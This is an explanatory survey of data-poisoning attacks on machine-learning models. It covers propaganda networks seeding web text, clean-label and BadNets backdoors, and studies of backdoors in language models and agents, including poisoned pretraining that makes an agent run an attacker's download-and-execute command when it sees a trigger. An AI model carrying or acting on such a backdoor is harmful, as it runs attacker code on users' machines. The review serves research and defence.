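Wikipedia has since changed its snapshots, though apparently not for this reason. The Wikimedia Foundation's January 2026 work ticket, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, records a decision to stop the mid-month snapshots and introduce a new export process. It lists stability as the advantage of the new files and does not mention poisoning. The new process draws on an internal table of current pages, updated daily, so attackers may have to time their edits differently. But the old system still produces the file of articles without discussion pages, which is probably the most convenient one for training.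 Monthly snapshots give attackers fewer opportunities, but the remaining snapshots are no harder to predict.

### Reports, ratings, paid labels and insiders

A developer who trains on users' reports or ratings gives every account holder some control over the labels. Attackers tried to exploit this in 2017 and 2018 to mislead Gmail's spam filter. They need enough accounts to outvote honest users on the items they care about, and the developer can give less weight to new accounts or to groups of accounts that always agree. Chatbot users can rate only answers the system has already produced, so an attacker must first get it to write an answer they want to reward.

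Paid labellers have more influence per person, because post-training uses relatively few examples. The attacker has to get a job with the developer or a contractor, or bribe somebody who has one. Developers can ask several people to judge the same item and compare the results, which works better against one dishonest worker than against a group. Written answers are harder to check this way because two honest people will write different ones.

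An insider who can edit the stored dataset does not have to get past the crawler or the filters. Someone who maintains a dataset could also replace both a file and its hash. Carlini and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the maintainers and the people who run the download tools are honest. The defenses are ordinary security measures, such as limiting who can change the data and recording every change.

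### The Pravda network

The most discussed suspected poisoning campaign outside laboratories involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, cites a count of over 3.6 million articles that the network published that year.

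Researchers suspect that the sites' intended readers are machines. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" describe a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. By 2026, DFRLab considered this intent almost certain. DFRLab cites no statement or document from the operators, so the motive remains an inference, but the volume and layout of the sites make it plausible. For example, the English-language site has a directory that helps crawlers find its pages.

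There is good evidence that Pravda material has reached the raw data from which developers build training sets. DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Those pages are a tiny part of the archive but could make up much of its material on an obscure subject.

It is unknown whether any model has learned from these pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it reproduced the rest. The test could not settle the question for Pravda because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. However, the model did reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, falsely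 claimed that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

The same test found no trace of a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that a page in the archive does not necessarily end up in a training set. This is correct, but a model may also have learned from a page without being able to recite it. DFRLab's broader statement that training data "has already been compromised" fits the RT article better than the Pravda network.

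Much of the public alarm about the Pravda network is based on chatbots' answers rather than their training data. A chatbot with web search can cite a Pravda page it has just found, even if its training data contain nothing from the network. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025) criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting as repetition some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

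In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers from four chatbots with web search to 13 questions based on Kremlin claims. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations were in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and most came from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. The sample is small, in English only, and from a single day in April 2025. Because the test covered search rather than training, it cannot show whether the network has influenced any model's parameters. The data void explanation also does not rule out a deliberate campaign, since flooding a neglected subject with articles is a sensible way to exploit a data void.

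A company can block a domain from its chatbot's search results in an afternoon, but this doesn't remove the domain's text from a model already trained on it. The makers of TildeOpen blocked the Pravda network's domains before training, along with other sites under EU sanctions, and believe they were the first to filter out Russian state propaganda at this stage. Domain blocks will miss copies on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts.

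Governments that control their own press can influence training data without disguising anything. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembles 118 million state media articles from two widely used collections of web text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, 2026) traced such material from open training sets to the answers of commercial models, and concluded that it changes how models talk about politics. Their audits date from 2023 and 2024, but in a follow-up, Messing, one of the researchers, found that newer models completed phrases from state media considerably more often. This research is better evidence than anything about Pravda that repeated political text can get through a developer's filters and affect a finished model. The articles are hardly poisoning in the usual sense, since most were presumably written for human readers.

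### Protest poisoning

Some people try to spoil training data to protest against AI companies that use creative work without permission. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to make small changes to their images before posting them online. People see almost the same picture, but to a model it looks like something other than what its caption describes. Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, so the mismatch teaches them a false connection. The artist only needs to post the image on a website that the developer will crawl. The developer can leave out the altered images if it can recognise them, or train on copies made before the artist altered them.

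TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement. Some members want to flood the internet with misleading AI-generated text, and others discuss uploading corrupted material in the hope that future models will learn from it. The article documents these intentions and the use of tools such as Nightshade, but gives no measurement of harm to any commercial model. It adds that companies filter their data, and that narrower systems with fewer checks, such as those used in hospitals or banks, may be more exposed than the chatbots the movement is targeting.

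Claims about military targets rest on even less evidence. ExecutiveGov, in an article promoting a defence conference, writes that adversaries are seeking to compromise the data used to train American defence systems. The article cites laboratory experiments and the Pravda network, but no case of anyone poisoning a defence system's training data.

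## How poisoned examples change what a model learns

Getting hostile examples into a training set achieves nothing unless they change the model in the way the attacker wants. The attacker usually does not run the training, so they have to work out in advance how it will respond to what they add. Researchers write this as a two-level optimisation, in which one problem sits inside another:

Attacker: choose P to make G(θ*) as large as possible

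Trainer: θ* = the θ with the smallest total loss on D and P together

D is the clean training data, and P is the set of poisoned examples, of which the attacker can usually add only a limited number. The model's parameters are θ (theta), and θ* is their values after training. G measures how well the attacker is doing, for example by the model's error rate on ordinary inputs. The attacker cannot set θ* directly, so they have to choose P so that the trainer produces a model with a high G by reducing the loss.

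### A small case

Suppose a classifier sorts numbers into two classes, A and B. It is trained on ten points at 2, labelled A, and ten points at 8, labelled B. Training computes the mean of each class and puts a threshold midway between the two means. (This is a simple case of minimising a loss, because the mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the points.) The threshold is 5, so the classifier labels 5.5 as B.

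The attacker wants the model to classify 5.5 as A. They can add points labelled A, but the developer rejects any value above 10. Each high point they add raises the mean of A, and a point at 10 raises it most.

| Points added at 10, labelled A | Mean of A | Threshold | Reading of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | B |
| 1 | 30/11 ≈ 2.73 | 5.36 | B |
| 2 | 40/12 ≈ 3.33 | 5.67 | A |

Two points are enough. Without the limit at 10, a single point at 14 would have been enough, because it would have moved the threshold to about 5.55. If the trainer had used medians instead of means, neither attack would have moved the threshold.

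The poisoned classifier still gets every clean training point right, because 2 is below 5.67 and 8 is above it. To make it fail on either group, the attacker would have to push the mean of A past 8, which takes more than 30 points at 10. Changing one answer can therefore take far fewer poisoned points than ruining a model.

Researchers distinguish three kinds of poisoning by which of the model's answers the attacker wants to change. In the terms used by Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning increases the error on inputs in general, targeted poisoning changes the answer to one chosen input, and backdoor poisoning changes the answers to all inputs that contain a trigger.

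### Lowering accuracy overall

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) solved the two-level problem for the support vector machine, a classifier that draws the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap between them. The boundary shifts smoothly when a training point moves a little, so an attacker can calculate which small change to a poisoned point would do the most damage.

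Biggio and colleagues' attack starts by copying an image from one class and giving it the other class's label. It then calculates how to change the pixels to raise the classifier's loss on a separate set of images, takes a small step in that direction, retrains the classifier and repeats until the loss stops rising. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images and about 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs they show, adding one such image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabelled image raised the error by much less when its pixels were left unchanged.

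These are individual runs on a very small training set, where a single image is 1% of the data, and the error varied a lot from run to run. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew all the training data. They call this generally unrealistic, though an attacker could use similar data instead. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a later result by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, in which an attacker who controlled 3% of the training set reduced test accuracy by 11% despite strong defences.

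The method is hard to apply to deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of parameters. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the exact two-level problem as intractable for such networks. It also reports that one team concluded, after the older methods failed, that neural networks resist poisoning better than other models. Those methods may have failed more because of their own limits than because the networks are resistant.

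Overall damage is also the easiest kind to notice, because a developer with clean evaluation data will see the accuracy fall. So an attacker who wants the poisoned model to stay in service needs a narrower goal.

### Changing the answer to one input

If the attacker controls the labels, the simplest method is to add the target to the training data with the wrong label, but a reviewer can catch this by looking at the example. Clean-label poisoning uses examples whose labels look correct, so the attacker can leave them on the web for the developer to collect and label. Clean-label poisoning is a restriction on the method rather than a fourth goal, and Vassilev and colleagues' index lists it under both availability and integrity attacks.

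Shafahi and colleagues showed how one such example can work. They wanted a network to read a particular photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog. They began with a photograph of a dog, the base b, and looked for a poisoned image p:

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here x is any candidate image, and f(x) is the network's internal representation of it, the list of numbers computed just before the final layer makes the decision. The double bars denote distance. The first term is small when the network represents x almost as it represents the fish, and the second is small when the pixels of x are close to those of the dog. The number β sets the weight of the second term.

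The poisoned image looks like a dog to a person, who labels it accordingly, but the model's internal representation places it next to the fish photograph. When the developer retrains the final layer, the boundary has to move to put the poisoned image on the dog side, and the nearby fish photograph ends up there too. Training doesn't correct this error because the fish photograph is not in the training set. The attacker never has to alter the fish photograph, which matters when someone else controls the input, such as a rival's email or a face at a staffed security desk.

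The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target and a single poisoned image among 1,801 training images. Accuracy on other images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang on the same task had succeeded 57% of the time.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Shafahi and colleagues knew the network and its parameters, though not the training data. The developer retrained only the last layer, which had more weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible.

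When the researchers let every layer of a smaller network change during retraining, a single poisoned image failed. The formula holds f fixed, but retraining altered the early layers until they represented the poisoned image as an ordinary member of its labelled class, while the target's representation stayed where it was. The researchers then made about 50 poisoned images from different bases and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30% opacity. This succeeded in about 60% of trials when the target was a bird and the bases were dogs. Targets that were unusual for their class were easier to attack, with a success rate of 70% for the least typical aeroplanes and 53% for random ones. In the researchers' own judgement, a reviewer would accept the blended images, though they concede that the blend is easier to see in some pairs of classes than in others.

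Later work relaxed two of these conditions. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, noted that clean-label attacks had needed complete knowledge of the victim's model, and produced poisoned images that also worked on unknown networks. *MetaPoison* approximated the two-level problem, so that the attacker accounts for the effect of training instead of assuming a fixed representation. It reports the first clean-label success against deep networks trained from scratch. Retraining every layer therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

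### Backdoors

A backdoor changes the answer for any input that contains the trigger, so the attacker does not need to know the input in advance. An addition to the threshold example shows why ordinary accuracy can stay the same. Let the classifier compute a score and answer B when the score is above zero:

score = x − 5 − w × s

The new input s is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, and w is a parameter set in training. In every clean example s is 0, so w × s is 0 whatever the value of w, and the clean data have no influence on w.

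Now the attacker adds examples with x = 8 and s = 1, labelled A. With w at 0, the classifier scores them 3 and misclassifies them. Training can correct this by raising w above 3, without affecting any clean example. If it settles on w = 4, an input of 8 with the trigger scores −1 and is classified as A, while an input of 8 without the trigger still scores 3. The developer's evaluation data contain no trigger, so the measured accuracy is identical to that of a clean model.

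A real network has no separate input for the trigger and has to learn to recognise it, but it usually has enough spare parameters to do so. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets*, using handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is always dark in the original images. They added copies of training images with the trigger and a false label, and trained a standard network on the result. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean images, and at least 99.9% of images with the trigger got the attacker's label. Some of the network's first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger.

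They then trained a detector on photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Three different stickers gave these results:

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
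| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Clean accuracy did not hold up equally well for all three. With the bomb sticker, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that the average across classes partly hides. A developer who checked each class separately might have noticed it, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop the backdoor caused without repeated training runs. In the digit experiments, clean error also rose as the share of poisoned images grew. A backdoor can leave clean accuracy intact only if the attacker limits the amount of poison and chooses a trigger that the network can separate from ordinary features.

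Part of the backdoor survived when Gu and colleagues reused the detector for Swedish signs. They retrained its last three layers on clean images and kept the earlier ones, which contained neurons that responded to the sticker. The retrained network got 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of stickered signs right, whereas a network without the backdoor got 70.2% of the stickered signs right. The 25% drop reported in their abstract comes from a stronger version of the attack, in which they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons. An attacker who can only contribute training data could not multiply the weights directly.

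The attacker in *BadNets* is the company that trains the model, and in some digit experiments Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings as well as the data. Their digit attack still worked when 10% of the training images were poisoned, which is far more than most outsiders could arrange. But Shafahi and colleagues cite another backdoor experiment from 2017 that needed only about 50 training examples, and for language models a few hundred documents can be enough. Researchers have also moved beyond visible stickers to triggers such as barely perceptible changes to an image, particular words or sentences, and even a style of writing (Li, Zhao and colleagues, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, 2026).

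### How much malicious data learning can tolerate

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that holds for any training method and any amount of data. In their model, each training example has a fixed chance m of being one that an adversary made up. The learner must produce a model with an error below e, whatever the true rule and however the inputs are distributed. They showed that no learner can guarantee this once m reaches

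e / (1 + e)

For an error of 5%, that is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) contains a simpler version of the proof, with only two possible inputs, u and v. Suppose that 95% of real inputs are u and 5% are v, and that two rules are possible. Both label u as 1, but rule 1 labels v as 1 and rule 2 labels it as 0. A model that gets v wrong has an error of 5%, so it fails.

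Whenever the adversary gets a turn, they supply v with the wrong label. At m = 4.76%, a set of 10,000 training examples looks like this on average:

| Example | If rule 1 is true | If rule 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| u labelled 1 | 9,048 honest | 9,048 honest |
| v labelled 1 | 476 honest | 476 false |
| v labelled 0 | 476 false | 476 honest |

The learner gets the same data in both cases. More examples would only repeat the same proportions, so the learner can do no better than guess. An adversary who controls a larger share of the data can use part of it to supply clean examples and keep the proportions the same.

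Deliberate changes to training data can do much more harm than random ones. If labels flip at random with probability r, a model's measured error is r + (1 − 2r) × its true error. With 20% of labels flipped, a perfect model appears to have an error of 20%, and a model with a true error of 5% appears to have one of 23%. The better model still has the lower measured error, so with enough data a learner can tolerate random flips at any rate below one half. A poisoner can do even more harm than Kearns and Li's adversary because, as *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* points out, a poisoner chooses which examples to tamper with, up to a budget, while that adversary can tamper only with examples selected at random.

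The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A model that guessed at random on every v would be wrong on half of them, for an error of 2.5%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) describes a method that halves the error in general. When a share m of the examples is malicious, the best possible error is about m/(1 − m) for fixed answers and half that for randomised ones.

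This bound covers the worst case for overall error, averaged over inputs as they normally arrive. If only 0.1% of the data are malicious, a good enough learner could in theory keep that average to about 0.1%, but it could still fail on rare inputs that an attacker chooses. Kearns and Li note that a learner may ignore very unlikely inputs, since these add a negligible amount of error. Inputs with a secret trigger fit that description. If one ordinary input in 100,000 happened to contain the trigger, a model that misread all of them would add 0.001 percentage points to its error and still meet the guarantee. The attacker, however, can supply the trigger whenever it is useful. The bound fails to rule out targeted poisoning for the same reason. The single image that Shafahi and colleagues added was less than 0.06% of the training data, and the model misread its target every time.

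## Poisoning large language models: how much it takes and what survives later training

Kearns and Li stated their limit as a share of the training data, and researchers who poisoned language models used to measure poison the same way. In one earlier experiment, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens, and it would grow with the size of the corpus. If an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus does not increase the amount of poison required. The poison's effect must also survive post-training, because few people use a language model that has only been pretrained.

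### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models to test whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and ran every combination three times.

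The backdoor made the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. Anthropic suggests in its account of the study that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless whenever they retrieve its pages.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and recording how much the perplexity of the output rose. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Text was already visibly worse after a rise of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity ended more than 200 above normal in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough to backdoor any of them. With 500, the backdoor appeared at nearly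 the same stage of training in all sizes.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For each standard corpus, the table shows the share these documents made up and the number of similar documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
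| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Under the older assumption, attacking the largest model takes more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as attacking the smallest. If the number needed is constant, a larger model takes no more work to attack, and its larger training set gives the developer more text to check and the attacker more places to put the poison.

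Extra clean text dilutes a backdoor little, probably because it almost never contains the trigger, as in the threshold example. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

The figure of 250 is specific to this attack. In a second set of experiments, the team resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In one test, the team fed the model batches containing only poisoned examples after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of normal training. In each case, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches of 1,024 examples, or roughly 4,100 examples in total. The amount of earlier clean text made no difference, but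 the attack took far more than 250 examples. Putting many poisoned examples in one batch made each of them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

Souly and colleagues say they have not assessed whether such backdoors would persist through realistic safety training. In an appendix, they report that their pretraining attacks did not survive the post-training they tried, but these tests used small models and only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers. Further pretraining on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor. The 72 runs therefore show how little poison can affect a freshly pretrained model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant.

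The team also tested only a few simple behaviours and does not know whether complex ones need more poisoned data. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training than to make it produce gibberish. It also argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting any text into the corpus. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

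### A backdoor that reaches the finished agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through the whole pipeline. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the open Qwen3 architecture. Each model's training data was 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% (about 500,000 documents) was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that work by writing terminal commands.

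This post-training had three stages. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained them on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded them for commands that completed a task.

The attacker wants the agent to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one planted command can serve many purposes. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers, so the victim's own request can supply the trigger and the attacker needs no access to the agent's input.

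The team also compared two designs for the poisoned documents. Some stated in ordinary prose that the trigger called for the command, and others were sample dialogues in which an assistant issued the command when it saw the trigger. The stated rules worked much better. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 92.7% of prompts after poisoning with stated rules, compared with 3.2% after poisoning with dialogues. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the stated rule as a fact, which clean post-training does not contradict, whereas clean conversations may overwrite a pattern learned from conversations.

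The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The rates for single attempts are much lower. The table gives both rates for the stated rules after all three stages of post-training. Each is an average over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempts |
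|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

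Hu and colleagues defend the higher measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is reasonable for an attack on many users, but the single-attempt rate better reflects how likely the attack is to succeed on any one request.

Repeating a request also helps the attacker less than the single-attempt rate suggests. In one run with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If every prompt had the same chance, the share with at least one success in 32 attempts would be

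1 − (1 − 0.0396)^32 ≈ 73%

The measured share was 20%. Some prompts must therefore set off the backdoor repeatedly, while most hardly ever do.

The team counted a success when the model wrote the command and did not measure whether any computer was infected. Another model judged that 98.5% of the commands for the file-path trigger, and 93.7% of those for the rare string, would have worked as written. An agent that asks permission before running a command would still give its user a chance to refuse.

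Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was 30.2% straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The test used file paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents, and paths that did appear gave almost the same result.

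Ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning to the developer. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a test of terminal commands, the finished poisoned agents got 11.5% exactly right, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. Without the trigger, the finished poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the clean models never did.

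### Fewer documents and a harder goal

For this attack, 250 poisoned documents were not enough. Hu and colleagues trained five models with that number, covering both triggers and all three sizes, and the finished agents never issued the command. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command in response to the rare string on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor had survived, but only weakly.

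The results at these smaller doses don't clearly show how success depends on the number of documents. With 50,000 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model responded on 0.8% of prompts, fewer than with 2,500. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller corpus reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, more than any of the three main runs at that model size, which used ten times as many documents. The team trained only one model at each of these settings, and their main results vary widely between runs. The main results also can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage, because all three model sizes had the same poison in the same amount of text.

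### Why another experiment found the opposite trend

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor was stronger in larger models, even after post-training. But Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included claims favouring one company or brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples.

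The researchers measured the effect by giving each model pairs of answers that differed only in which name they favoured, and counting how often it assigned the higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice. Clean models did so 51–57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added at two of the three doses tested.

| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after |
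|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

At the higher dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lower dose, the remaining effect showed no steady trend with model size. Each pair of names had only 20 test questions, so a difference of one or two points means little.

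Graf and colleagues increased the amount of training text with model size, so at the same poisoning percentage the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest. This may explain why the lower percentage had a larger effect on the larger models before fine-tuning, as the work of Souly and colleagues would suggest. It also makes the decline after fine-tuning more striking, because the models trained on the most poison retained the least of its effect.

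The two teams' different goals probably explain much of the disagreement. Graf and colleagues' poison has no trigger and is meant to change answers to ordinary questions. Clean fine-tuning data is also largely ordinary questions and answers, so it can act on the same behaviour. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents appears only when the trigger is present, and their clean data did not train the models to respond differently to the trigger. But a trigger does not guarantee survival, since the gibberish backdoor had one and did not survive in Souly and colleagues' tests. Hu and colleagues wrongly cite that backdoor as having survived.

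The measures also differ. Counting exact commands over 32 attempts has a baseline of zero and detects rare but harmful behaviour, while comparing probabilities has a baseline near 50% and can detect a slight preference that might never change a written answer. Graf and colleagues also used much less varied poison, repeating 40 short texts many times for each pair of names. Hu and colleagues used documents on thousands of topics to help the association carry over to new situations.

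The results are compatible, and together they mean that larger models can't simply be called more or less vulnerable after post-training. A fair comparison would require planting a triggered command and an untriggered preference in the same models and applying the same post-training.

### How poison affects quality on clean text

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much poison harms a model's predictions on clean text. They compared a poisoned model's perplexity with that of a matched clean one and found that the relative increase roughly followed a power law:

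increase ≈ C × (poison share)^a

In the team's experiments, the exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. By standard mathematics, it should be 2. Near the best parameters for clean data, the loss rises with the square of the distance from them, so if a small share of poison moves the parameters by a proportional distance, doubling the poison should quadruple the damage.

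Halder and colleagues prove that no smooth loss function of this kind can produce such an exponent. Their explanation is that much of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples. A training method that limits the influence of these examples lets in less of the poison but also loses some of this information.

They solved this trade-off exactly for a simplified regression problem, in which a number q describes how quickly extreme values become rare. The predicted exponent is q/(q + 2) when data are scarce relative to the number of quantities to learn, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth when data are scarce and to a hundredth when they are plentiful. Simulations of the regression problem matched both predictions.

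The evidence for language models is weaker. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that contained a trigger followed by gibberish or French. These runs led them to the power law, but its link to the regression problem depends on assumptions about training that they call hypotheses. They used larger shares of poison than most studies of attacks and warn that the law may not extend to very small shares.

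The theory also does not predict whether a trigger will work, so it is not evidence for or against the figure of 250 documents. It does suggest that developers should not expect a tiny amount of poison to cause a noticeable loss of general quality, because under any of these exponents the damage shrinks towards zero as the poisoned share does.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data and feedback

Souly and colleagues also tested poisoned post-training data by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger. The team saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

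In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 fine-tuning examples was enough for the attack to succeed on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost none without it. Those 90 were 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, in a fine-tuning set of 24,500.

Clean preference training with DPO then deactivated this backdoor, but it had almost no effect on the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents. One possible reason is that the clean preference data taught models to avoid harmful answers, the behaviour this backdoor switched off. Hu and colleagues used similar preference data, but their backdoor concerned terminal commands. This cannot fully explain the difference, because their backdoor also survived training on tens of thousands of clean command examples.

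An attacker who can influence human feedback can poison a model without writing any harmful text. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes poisoned feedback in which the preferred and rejected answers are swapped whenever the prompt contains the trigger. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to score the worse answer higher when the trigger is present, and the assistant then learns to produce it. Souly and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr, and by Fu and colleagues, that found attacks on preference data feasible. Such an attack could be more durable than poisoning sample answers alone, because it corrupts a training stage that might otherwise repair the damage.

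Some attacks need no fixed trigger. In *CORDYCEPS*, Shao, Fleming and Baluta (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data so that models followed instructions hidden in innocent-looking text. They report success rates of up to 93% after applying backdoor defences. Their main experiments poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning data, a share few outsiders could control, but the attack kept about 90% of its effectiveness when they poisoned only 1%.

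### What is unknown about the largest models

None of these pretraining experiments went beyond 13 billion parameters or 260 billion tokens. The first section estimated 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters, which is about 42 times the largest corpus Souly and colleagues used. Their result makes it plausible that a few hundred documents would still plant a simple backdoor at that scale, but nobody has published a test.

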